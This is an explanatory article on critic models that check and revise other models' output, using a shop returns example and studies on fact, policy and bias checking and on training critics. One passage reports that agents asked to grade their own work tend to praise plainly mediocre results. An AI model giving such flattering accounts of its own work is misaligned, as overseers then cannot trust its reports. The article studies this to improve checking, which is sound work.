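# Critic models that check another model's output: how revision loops work, how they compare with control systems, and how they fail

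## What is a critic model, and how does a revision loop run?

A critic model is a language model that reads what another language model has written, decides whether it is acceptable and, if not, describes what is wrong. A rewrite usually follows before anyone sees the text. Developers run critics in report-writing tools, coding agents and systems that search for mathematical proofs, mostly because language models write fluently whether or not they have the facts right, and because checking by hand is slow. In mathematics, for example, AI systems now produce papers much faster than referees can review them (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*).

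The model that writes the first draft is the *generator*. The critic returns a *verdict*, its decision to accept or reject the draft, and a *critique*, its written account of the fault. The model that rewrites the draft is the *reviser*, which is very often the generator under a different prompt. *Source material* means everything the draft had to respect, such as the customer's question, a policy text, retrieved documents or the results of tool calls. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, divides the roles in much the same way and compares generator, critic and reviser to a patient, a doctor and a treatment.

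### The loop in steps

Write *x* for the task, *y* for the draft and *c* for the critique.

1. The generator receives *x* and writes *y*.
2. The critic receives *x* and *y*, and returns a verdict and *c*.
3. If the verdict is a rejection, the reviser receives *x*, *y* and *c* and writes a new *y*, which goes back to step 2.

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer whose headphones arrived 40 days ago asks the support bot whether they can still return them, and the generator drafts "Yes, you have 60 days from delivery." The critic receives the question, the policy and the draft. It rejects the draft and writes that the policy allows 30 days and that this order is past the limit. The reviser then writes a new draft explaining that the return period was 30 days and has ended. The critic accepts this version and the bot sends it.

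Revision loops differ in how much each model sees from earlier rounds. In Self-Refine, an early revision loop by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), the reviser's prompt contains every earlier draft and critique so that the reviser can avoid repeating mistakes. In Rethlas, an open-source proof-writing agent that Liu describes, the generator keeps its working notes and failed approaches from round to round, but a fresh critic judges each submission and sees only the proof and its references. This is meant to prevent the reasoning behind a mistake from misleading the critic too.

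The loop also needs a rule for stopping. The obvious rule is to stop when the critic accepts the output, and the standard for acceptance can be strict. Rethlas accepts a proof only when the critic's report lists no critical errors and no gaps. Most designs also cap the number of rounds. Madaan and colleagues allowed four. Anthropic's hosted agents stop after three by default and twenty at most, according to the feature's manual page, *Define outcomes*. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) puts the usual number in deployed systems at one or two.

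Repetition is another reason to stop the loop. At temperature zero, the setting that removes random variation from a model's choice of words, the same input produces the same reply, so asking again without new information wastes money. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) therefore end the loop when the same failure message comes back twice, and pass the case to a person or a stronger model.

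If the number of iterations is capped, the loop can end on a draft the critic never accepted. Self-Refine returns the last version. Anthropic's agents report "max_iterations_reached" in that case and "satisfied" when the critic accepts a draft, so the surrounding software can treat the two differently.

### Four outcomes and three measures

In the headphones exchange, the critic made a correct catch. If it had accepted the 60-day draft, that would have been a missed error, and the customer would have posted the headphones only to have the shop refuse them.

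In a false rejection, the critic objects to a correct draft. For example, the generator gives the 30-day return limit correctly, but the critic rejects it because it misreads a 60-day warranty clause further down the policy as the return period. This can do more harm than wasting a round, because a reviser that follows the critique will replace the correct number with the wrong one.

In a botched repair, the critic correctly identifies a problem but the reviser fails to fix it. For example, the critic rejects the 60-day draft for the right reason, but the reviser changes only the number, leaving "Yes, you have 30 days from delivery." That answer is still wrong on day 40. Scoring only the critic would never reveal this failure, but a second pass through step 2 might.

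Now let the shop's bot write 1,000 replies, 100 of them wrong, and let the critic sort them like this (again invented numbers):

| | Critic rejects | Critic accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong replies | 80 | 20 |
| 900 correct replies | 45 | 855 |

*Recall* is the share of wrong outputs that the critic rejects, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false-rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, here 45 of 900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of the critic's complaints that identify a real fault. Suppose each of the 125 rejections carries one complaint, and that of the 80 complaints about wrong replies, 72 point out the wrong return period and 8 object to the tone. Precision is then 72 of 125, or about 58%. The 8 rejections over tone still count towards recall because the replies were wrong, but their complaints don't help the reviser correct the return period.

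Precision also depends on how good the generator is. If a new bot makes only 20 errors in 1,000 replies, the same critic catches 16 of them and wrongly rejects 49 good replies, so just over three quarters of the replies it rejects are good.

Recall alone is easy to inflate, since a critic that rejects everything scores 100%. OSVerify, a proof-checking system that Liu describes, is therefore designed to maximize recall at a fixed limit on false rejections. (Liu counts a correct proof as the "positive" case, so recall appears there as the true negative rate and the false-rejection rate as the false negative rate.) With a 5% limit and a deliberately weak model, gpt-oss-120b, a single critic call had a recall of 54.4% on the Hard2Verify benchmark. On Putnam100, a set of 58 wrong and 50 correct solutions, its recall was zero because it could stay under the limit only by accepting everything. Pooling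 16 votes raised recall to 69.2% on Hard2Verify and 38.4% on Putnam100. OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another confirms or dismisses each of them, reached 84.7% and 70.4%. Both test sets are small. Hard2Verify has only 37 correct solutions, so the 5% limit amounts to fewer than two of them, and one or two extra false rejections could change a method's score considerably.

### Validators, reward models and self-critique

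A *validator* is an ordinary program that checks a property exactly, such as a test suite or a word counter. The shop could write one that finds the number before "days" in each reply and compares it with 30. It would stop the 60-day draft every time, using very little computation. But it would pass "Yes, you have 30 days from delivery", because the number is right and only the "Yes" is misleading. A critic can catch that, though it will sometimes be wrong.

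Handschuh and colleagues sort the failures of a model's reply into six kinds. Explicit rules can identify five, including a wrong format, a quotation that does not occur in the source and an action the system does not permit. Nobody can detect the sixth, "plausible but wrong", from the reply alone; that takes source material, a second reader or a person. The distinction matters a lot in mathematics, where exact checking is possible in principle. *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that two recent proof-writing systems, Danus and Ansatz, accept intermediate claims after a language model reviews them, whereas in formal proof checking a program verifies each step.

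A *reward model* reads an output and returns a score with no explanation. The score is useful for training, where an algorithm adjusts a model to raise its scores, and for picking the best of several drafts. It is much less useful for revision. A score of 0.2 for the 60-day reply would justify withholding it, but the reviser would have to guess what to change. Pan and colleagues count both kinds of model as critics and distinguish them by feedback format, but here "critic" means a model that writes a critique.

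In *self-critique*, one model is both generator and critic. Much of the early work on revision loops for language models focused on this arrangement. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used it to make training data in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022). They gave a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. They then asked the model to identify how its answer was harmful, and next to rewrite it. Each prompt went through four rounds, each using one of 16 written principles chosen at random, and the revised answers became examples for fine-tuning. The loop had no verdict on whether an answer needed revision. The critique request assumed there was harm to find, which may be part of why the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals.

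Self-Refine followed in March 2023 and moved the loop from training to everyday use, with one model, three prompts and no further training. Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, most of it from the early rounds. On a task that asked for one sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, scores rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one revision, then to 46.7 and 49.7. Scores on arithmetic word problems rose by 0.2 points at most. ChatGPT's critique of its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and gains rose above 5 points when an outside source flagged the wrong answers. The reviser could therefore repair at least some of these solutions, but the critic's recall was too low, so it missed errors that the reviser could have fixed. Researchers have disputed ever since how far models can correct themselves without outside evidence.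 By August 2023 there was enough work of this kind for Pan and colleagues to publish a survey, which sorted it by where the feedback comes from, what form it takes and whether correction happens in training, during generation or afterwards.

The two early papers report different results on whether a written critique helps. When Madaan and colleagues replaced specific feedback with generic feedback on a task of reversing a text's sentiment, the score fell from 43.2 to 31.2, and with no feedback it fell to zero. Bai and colleagues also tried skipping the critique and asking for a revision directly. Small models did worse without the critique, and large ones did about as well. The most likely explanation is that the revision request already listed what to remove, such as harmful, racist or illegal content, so the critique had little to add. In the shop's case, the critique contains the one fact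 the reviser needs.

Many later designs separate the generator and critic roles, at least by giving each its own prompt and context (the text a model can see at one time). The practical reason, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post on long-running coding agents, is that agents asked to grade their own work tend to praise it, even when it is plainly mediocre. Anthropic found that a separate critic was also lenient at first, but that tuning it to be sceptical was far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

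### What happens after the verdict

A critic's verdict has an effect only when software acts on it, by blocking the output, sending it back for revision or passing it to a person. Many systems combine these actions. Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind (2026), releases a solution that its critic judges correct and sends one that needs minor fixes to a reviser. It can also report that it has failed to solve the problem, which DeepMind says saved researchers time. For the shop, blocking alone would leave a customer with no reply, so it makes sense to try one or two revisions and then, if the reply still fails, pass it to a member of staff.

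Handschuh and colleagues recommend ranking the outcomes by strictness when a wrong release would do much more harm than a delay. Their example is a payment desk with the verdicts release, hold and block. Several checkers look at each payment, the strictest verdict applies, and a checker that crashes or returns something unreadable counts as "hold". That last rule is easy to forget, and in a hackathon they describe, one system recorded an unreachable judge as a "yes" and another recorded a garbled reply as "clean". They advise against this scheme when the strict outcome is harmful, such as withholding an emergency call.

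### Where these loops run in 2026

In March 2026, Microsoft added a feature called Critique to Researcher, the report-writing agent in its Copilot assistant. An OpenAI model drafts the report, then Anthropic's Claude reviews it against a rubric and writes the improved version. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, reported that this beat the single-model version on a benchmark of 100 research tasks, by 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. Another language model, GPT-5.2, did the scoring. Because Claude is both critic and reviser, we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from catching errors and how much from having a second model improve the writing. In September 2026, Microsoft still limited the feature to customers in its early-access programme.

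In the revision loop that Anthropic sells as a component, a developer writes a rubric, and a grader with its own context checks the agent's work against it and explains which criteria failed. According to the manual, criteria should be specific, such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values", because vague ones produce noisy grades. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) demonstrate the loop in *Outcomes* on a research brief with citations, where the grader opens every link and checks every quotation before the brief can pass.

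In the coding experiments described in Anthropic's engineering post, the critic clicked through the running application as a user would, and the work went back to the generator if it scored below the threshold on any criterion. When asked for a retro game maker, a single agent built one whose games did not respond to input. The full system, which combined a planning agent, a generator and a critic, built one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. This was a single comparison, judged by the person who built the system. When a stronger model arrived, the developer found that the critic was unnecessary on tasks the generator now handled reliably, but still worth its cost on the harder parts of a build.

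## How does a critic check facts, policy and bias, and what must it be shown?

The shop's bot can make several largely unrelated kinds of error. It can state the wrong return period, which is a factual error. It can offer a refund that the shop's rules forbid, which breaks policy. It can also write warmly to Emily and curtly to Mohammed, which is bias even if both replies are accurate and within the rules. A critic needs the returns page to detect the wrong return period, the rule to detect the forbidden refund, and another reply for comparison to detect the bias.

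### Checking facts

Suppose the bot writes, "You can return the headphones within 60 days of delivery, and return postage is free." A typical fact-checking critic would check this in three steps.

1. It splits the draft into claims that can be true or false separately. Here they are that the return period lasts 60 days, that it starts at delivery, and that return postage is free.
2. It looks for evidence on each claim, either in the source material or with a search tool.
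3. It decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

The returns page gives 30 days from delivery, so it contradicts the claim about how long the return period lasts and supports the claim about when it starts. The page doesn't mention postage. Postage may well be free, but the bot had no grounds for promising that, so the reviser should look it up or leave it out. Without the first step, the critic could report only that something in the sentence was wrong.

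*CRITIC* (2023), which appeared two months after Self-Refine, added outside evidence to the revision loop. The model drafts an answer, then critiques it using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, so the critique can contain information the model did not have when it wrote the draft. Like Self-Refine, the method needs no extra training.

Many assistants now use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system retrieves passages relevant to a question and the generator answers from them. This gives a critic evidence to check the answer against, but the passages can be incomplete or irrelevant. *RAG-Critic* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a critic that reads the question, the passages and the answer, judges whether there is an error, and labels its type. The labels come from a hierarchy that runs from seven broad types to more than 4,000 narrow ones. If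 the critic finds an error, a planning model uses the labels to write a short program from five functions, which retrieve documents, rewrite the question, split it, refine a document and generate an answer. For one question about shortwave radio, the critic reported irrelevant passages and a misread context, so the program clarified the question, summarised each passage and answered again.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, this loop raised the average score over seven datasets from 28.7 to 34.0, where the score measures word overlap with a reference answer. Self-Refine, which the team ran for comparison, lowered it to 22.2. On a separate test of 1,900 answers, half of them wrong, the trained critic caught 96.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 4.2% of the correct ones. Among general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B correctly judged about 78% to 80% of both the wrong and the correct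 answers. Claude 3.5 caught 89.3% of the wrong answers but rejected 53.3% of the correct ones, while Llama 3.1 70B rejected only 4.8% of the correct ones but caught just 42.7% of the wrong ones. The test favors the trained critic, because Dong and colleagues built it from the same error hierarchy and the same nine datasets as the critic's training data. Even such an accurate critic added only about five points to the final score, as a reviser that learns its answer is wrong often has no better one to offer.

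The comparison in step 3 doesn't require a large language model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), an October study from the company Hosho, describes a program that uses a small entailment model, which only estimates whether one statement follows from another. The program links each claim in an answer to sentences in the source, looks for patterns such as a conflict or a missing link, and lists the evidence behind every complaint. On 390 answers it found 92.7% of the marked errors, against 91.5% for a language model that also had the source, and it raised 5.6 false complaints per correct answer against 7.5. Without these links, the same entailment model found only 64% of the errors when it compared sentences pair by pair. The program fails on summaries, though. It flagged 96% of the faulty ones and 92% of the correct ones, because a good summary paraphrases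 and the entailment model treats paraphrase as unsupported.

### Checking a policy

For a policy check, the critic has to interpret a rule. If a shop's rule is "do not promise refunds after 30 days", the critic must decide whether "I'm sure we can sort something out" counts as a promise. The verdict can depend on the rule's exact wording. In an example from *AdaGuard* (2026), a failed tool call breaks a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it.

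Older safety classifiers learn to tell safe content from unsafe content using thousands of examples that people have labeled under a policy. They are never shown the policy itself, so they must be retrained whenever it changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a written policy and the content to check, reason in writing about how the policy applies, and return a verdict. A games forum could write a rule about posts on cheating and start using it the same day.

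The accompanying report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), gives an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one. These figures look low because the scoring is strict. The model sees several policies at once and gets credit only if it is right about every one. The much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that reasoning through a policy takes a lot of time and compute. In its own products, it often runs small, fast classifiers first and uses the reasoning model only on the content they flag. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

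OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not match the policy. This doesn't affect a system that only blocks content, as long as the verdict is right. But in a revision loop, a reviser that uses the reasoning as a critique could change the text to follow a rule that isn't in the policy.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) divides the process of getting from a rule to a verdict into three stages. For example, a customer might ask the shop's bot to write a story in which a clerk explains how to return a used item as new.

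1. *Intent.* The critic works out what the user is really after, which here is a way to cheat the shop.
2. *Policy.* It picks out the few rules that could apply, such as one against helping with fraud, and checks each of them.
3. *Verdict.* It returns a short string such as "unsafe, policy 4", which names the rule and which ordinary software can read.

To save time, the critic carries out the first two stages in ten internal steps without writing them out, and runs about 11 times faster than a comparable model that reasons in text. This suits a filter, but a reviser would get only the number of the rule, without the reasoning behind it.

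A critic that names a rule may not have relied on it. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting the broken rule from the policy and leaving everything else in place, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to enforce custom policies, did so in 36%. Changing the order of the rules, which didn't affect the right answer, also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

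Critics often fail to apply the safety policy they are shown, probably because they rely on what they learned about safety in training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as critics and found that their accuracy was about the same with and without an ordinary safety policy in the prompt. The team then tried altered policies. One allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content, and another banned even neutral information on sensitive subjects. On a multilingual test set, the critics should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5%. Most could follow a policy that banned only ball sports, so they could apply an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with what they had learned. Renaming "safe" and "unsafe" as classes 1 and 2 more than doubled the share of verdicts that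 changed.

This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that removing the whole policy cut accuracy by 12 to 20 points. Their policies contained custom rules that no model could guess, whereas the standard policy in the other study mostly matched the judgments the critics would make without it. A high score on a standard policy is therefore weak evidence that the critic is using the policy. A developer can test this by reversing a rule and counting how many verdicts change.

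Background knowledge is easier to supply. When Alloula and colleagues gave the critics explanations of slang and events too recent to be in their training data, the critics' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 0.06.

Real policies also contain exceptions. The shop might refuse refunds after 30 days unless the item is faulty, and then require a photograph of the fault. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how critics handle such complications, using 1,000 conversations with three policies each. The critic must identify exactly which rules each conversation breaks. GPT-5.5, the best model overall in this June test, did so in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts.

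Part of that decline comes from the larger number of rules. The simple policies average 16 rules, and a critic that judges each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 16 right only about 52% of the time. The policies with exceptions average 29 rules, and the same critic would get all of them right about 31% of the time, so GPT-5.5 could drop to 35.3% without getting worse at judging individual rules. The invented concepts do seem harder apart from the number of rules, since 96% accuracy over 33 rules would still give about 26%. Some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels, because language models wrote the conversations and rules and other models set the labels by majority vote, though experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they sampled.

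Smaller critics did very badly when a policy was long and had exceptions. In cases with exceptions, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model found the exact set 2.0% of the time when it read the whole policy, and 42.3% of the time when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context arranged for it. GPT-5.5 gained much less on average. Judging rules separately costs more because the critic runs once per rule, but a shop with a dozen rules could easily afford it. Zhang and colleagues also found that when models misjudge simple rules, it is often because they match keywords, so a chatbot that quotes or denies a forbidden statement can get the same verdict as one that makes it.

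If the critic only has to decide whether the content breaks any rule, a small model can do nearly as well as a large one. *AdaGuard* (2026), a different system from the one of the same name above, has 4 billion parameters and scored 88.2 on changing policies, against 88.8 for a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. A yes-or-no verdict is enough to block a reply, but to repair one, the reviser needs to know which rule it broke.

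### Checking for bias

The usual test for bias is to change one attribute and see whether the answer changes. The shop could take a real complaint, change only the customer's name from "Emily" to "Mohammed", and have the bot answer both versions. If one customer gets a refund and the other gets a refusal, the bot may be biased, but a generator's replies also vary at random, so the test needs many pairs.

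In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) ran this test on medical exam questions. They added one of six demographic descriptions to each case and compared each model's answer with its answer to the plain version. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). Even the steadiest model, MedGemma 27B, changed 16.0% of its answers. Some of these changes might be justified, because details such as age and sex can matter to a diagnosis, and no clinician reviewed the results. The count shows how sensitive the models are to a patient's description, which is a reason to investigate but not a measure of bias.

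A critic needs a rubric to compare two whole messages, which is harder than comparing two diagnoses. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) studied climate change messages that language models had written for particular audiences. The messages included 660 pairs whose intended audiences differed only in gender (male or female) and 1,980 pairs whose audiences differed only in age group. One model proposed rewrites. A second model, the critic, rated how far the two messages in a pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth, each on a scale from 0 to 3. It kept a rewrite only if the average difference fell and the text stayed close to the original. A third model, which had no part in choosing the rewrites, then rated the final pairs.

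A loop that keeps a rewrite only when its critic's score improves will always show an improvement on that score, so a third model is needed to rate the results independently. By its ratings, the main method reduced the average difference by 0.022 points for gender and 0.026 for age. Islam acknowledges that such small effects may not matter to any reader. Using a different independent model changed the ratings by up to 0.78 points, roughly 30 times the size of these reductions.

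The study also tried a different target, a formula that scores each message for persuasive language:

*P*(*y*) = *A*(*y*) + *C*(*y*) + 0.1 × *I*(*y*)

Here *A* counts words that express agency, *C* measures certainty and hedging, and *I* measures commands. The bias score for a pair is the absolute difference between its two *P* values. Simple word substitutions cut the average gender gap on this score from 0.727 to 0.309, but both independent models rated the messages as more different than before, by 0.053 and 0.063 points. A bias repair can also damage the content. One rewrite that passed all the checks had changed the age group the message addressed and one of its recommendations.

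People therefore settle disputes about facts, policy and bias in different ways. If two people disagree about the return period, they can check the returns page. If they disagree about whether the bot made a promise, the page won't settle it, but the shop's owner can rewrite the rule to cover the case. With bias, they may agree on what both replies say and still disagree about whether fairness requires the same tone or only the same refund. Somebody has to choose a standard before the critic can check for bias, and a critic with a different rubric may reach the opposite verdict on the same two replies.

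### The same critic with and without the source material

All these methods assume that the critic has something to check against, but many deployed critics don't. A common prompt contains the user's question and the answer but leaves out the retrieved passages, the system prompt and the results of tool calls. Kumar and colleagues measured how much worse critics do without this material. They took seven public datasets in which people had marked the errors or a program could check them, and ran the same critic with the same instructions, once with the source material and once without.

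In one case, someone wanted to know how much people typically pay to build a second floor onto their house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. This reads like a careful refusal to guess, and the critic accepted it in three separate runs without the passages. It rejected the reply when it was shown the passages, because the first passage gives a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

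The study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims from the LLM-AggreFact dataset. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of correct claims that the critic accepts. Without the source documents, the three critics scored between 0.565 and 0.587, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the documents, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The documents raised scores by about 0.2, while the choice of critic changed them by only about 0.02, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini. On answers from the dataset that includes the house question, Opus had an F1 score of 0.217 without the source, while a cheaper critic scored 0.336 with it.

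A critic without source material can catch most errors but also reject many correct sentences. On news summaries, it flagged 93% of the faulty sentences and 80% of the correct ones. When given the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences but found a slightly smaller share of the errors. In the shop, a critic without source material would question nearly every return period because it couldn't confirm any of them.

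The number of extra errors a critic finds when shown the source is less certain. In one comparison, a small language model judged whether each of the critic's complaints matched one of 562 marked errors in question answering and similar tasks. By that measure, recall rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it. Under a rule that looked only for overlapping quotations, recall was 95% without the source and 92% with it. This rule credits the critic for quoting a faulty passage even if its complaint is about something else, so it probably overstates what a critic can do without the source. The LLM-AggreFact figures avoid this problem because they are based only on a verdict for each claim.

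The benefit also varies with the task. For long documents, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700. In two sets of translations out of English, adding the original text lowered recall by 7 to 11 points. The gain was generally largest for errors that nobody could see from the output alone. The study predicted this pattern from W. Ross Ashby's theory of regulation, but most of its numerical predictions from that theory failed. Of 81 predictions the team wrote down in advance and tested, 32 met its thresholds.

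### Which material to show, and how much

Showing the critic a correct answer, which many test sets already contain, can help or hurt depending on the task. On news summaries, the critic's balanced accuracy was 0.769 with the article alone but fell to 0.618 when it also saw a good human-written summary. With only the human summary it scored 0.552, no better than with neither. Two good summaries of an article can select different facts, and the critic apparently rejected true sentences because the human writer had left them out. On questions with a single correct answer, the critic scored 0.919 with that answer, 0.852 with the background knowledge and 0.645 with neither.

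Giving a critic the wrong document is worse than giving it none. Kumar and colleagues found 7.5 false complaints per correct answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with a source that belonged to another question. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents did much less harm, lowering recall by 2 to 5 points.

Even the user's question can mislead a critic that isn't given background knowledge. On one question-answering dataset, such a critic rejected 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. The critic may have used the question to work out its own answer and rejected anything different, but this explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording.

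The critic does not need the whole source. In a test on 166 answers, the three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the text, and a critic shown only those sentences kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source (0.908 against 0.927). False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per correct answer, enough to miss the target the team had set in advance. Showing the critic everything except those sentences nearly tripled the false complaints. For the shop, this suggests sending the paragraphs on returns without the rest of the terms and conditions. The risk is that a line such as "clearance items are final sale" might not resemble the draft and could easily be left out.

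The format of the material matters too. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the critic to cite one for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88, but lowered recall by half a point. Listing the requirements that the answer had to meet removed about 3.6 false complaints per correct answer, more than any other change, but did not help the critic find more errors. Having the critic first restate the source in its own words made it worse, lowering its accuracy on long summaries from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful.

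The same material helps the generator more than it helps the critic. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45% of a set of questions correctly from memory, 95% when given the relevant knowledge, and 20% when given knowledge about something else. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32%, 93% and 20% in the same three conditions. If the bot keeps inventing return periods, the shop should first check that the generator's prompt contains the returns page.

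### When a reviser acts on the critique

Kumar and colleagues also ran full revision loops, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the critique and the original generator rewrote its answer. The main test used IFEval, a dataset of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A validator, not a language model, scored the responses. Two small generators, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, wrote 1,080 responses, which had to satisfy a total of 1,664 constraints.

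The responses met 84% of the constraints before revision and 70% after one round of feedback from a critic that saw only the response. They met 87% after a request to revise with no critique, 88% after feedback from a critic that could see the instruction, and 90% after the validator provided an exact list of the failed constraints.

The reviser repaired about as many constraints with feedback from the critic that lacked the instruction (90) as with the bare request (98), but it broke far more, 331 against 56. Those 331 were about 24% of the constraints that the drafts had satisfied. The critic had wrongly criticized the drafts on 185 of them, and the other 146 broke as a side effect of edits made for other reasons. For example, if an instruction asks for a reply entirely in capitals, a critic that can't see it may well report the capitals as a fault, and a reviser that follows the critique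 will remove them.

This critic was shown less than most deployed critics, which at least see the user's request. In an unplanned, exploratory follow-up on 300 of the responses, the critic saw the request with only the constraints removed, as if a developer had put them in a hidden system prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points, with 66 broken and 28 fixed. Two repeats gave drops of 8.0 and 8.4 points. A shop has much the same setup if it keeps its returns policy in the bot's system prompt and sends the critic only the customer's message and the draft.

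When the critic saw only the response, the share of constraints met across the same 300 responses fell with each round of revision, from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%. Revising only in response to the critic's most serious complaint reduced the first-round loss from about 10 points to 4. Showing the critic a random 63% of the constraints produced a gain of 4.2 points instead, nearly as much as the 4.8 points from showing all of them.

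The team repeated the loop on question answering and on arithmetic word problems:

| After one round | Instructions: constraints met | Questions: answers correct | Arithmetic: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Critic without the source material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Bare request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Critic with the source material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
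| Exact report from a validator | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The question-answering column is the most realistic, because the critic saw the question and lacked only the background knowledge. Its feedback still lowered the score, although asking for a revision without any feedback did about as much harm. On arithmetic, asking without feedback was the worst option and made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. The reviser can check its work against an instruction by rereading it, but it has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, and the request itself may suggest that the answer is wrong.

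Even with the source material, Gemini's critiques barely helped, and they made arithmetic results slightly worse. They contained too many false complaints. On IFEval, they wrongly flagged about half of the constraints that the responses had already satisfied. In the 300-response test, Gemini's written feedback gained 5.9 points, the same as the bare request. A score from 1 to 5 with no explanation gained 3.6, and the validator's list gained 7.4.

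In another exploratory test, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the critic. Without the source material, it also lowered the scores, by 9.2 points on instructions, 7.3 on questions and 3.7 on arithmetic. With the source material, it raised the same scores by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, and two repeats of each test gave gains of similar size.

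## How is a critic trained to find errors without inventing them?

Most of the critics in the revision loops above were general-purpose models with a prompt, and their worst fault was objecting too often. Training can improve on a prompt, but the most obvious reward, a point for every real error reported and no penalty for a false one, makes this fault worse. The critic then scores best by reporting anything that could conceivably be wrong.

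Take the shop's newer bot again, with its 20 errors in 1,000 replies. Suppose that training with this reward raises the critic's recall from 80% to 95% and its false-rejection rate from 5% to 20% (invented numbers again):

| | Wrong replies caught | Correct replies rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 25% |
| After training | 19 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 9% |

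The trained critic catches three more errors and rejects 147 more good replies.

To keep a critic from inventing errors, developers can penalize false complaints during training, but they need a way to tell which complaints are false. They have used human raters, test suites and second models for this.

### Planted bugs and human ratings

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to critique code. Critiques of ordinary code are hard to rate because the rater may not know whether an obscure complaint is right, or may miss the same bug the critic missed. OpenAI therefore had contractors plant bugs in the code.

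1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as a code reviewer would.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compares four critiques of the program, three from models and one taken from the contractor's own description. The ratings cover whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems, made trivial complaints or described a problem that doesn't exist, and how good it was overall.
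4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the critic so that its critiques score higher.

CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than the paid reviewers, who took a median of 50 minutes per program. On bugs ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons. But CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments and deleted the bad ones wrote critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's but invented fewer bugs.

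OpenAI also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% in a separate check without critiques. The critic was clearly finding errors that people had missed, though most of its reports did not lower the rating substantially.

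Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs and also contained more false ones. Training improved both sides of this trade compared with a similar model that lacked the critique data, but did not remove it. McAleese and colleagues made it adjustable instead. Their system generates 28 candidate critiques for each program and picks the one with the highest value of

*r* + *λ* × *n*

where *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and *λ* is a setting that the developer chooses. A higher *λ* favors longer critiques, with more real bugs and more invented ones. They did not know which setting would be best for training other models.

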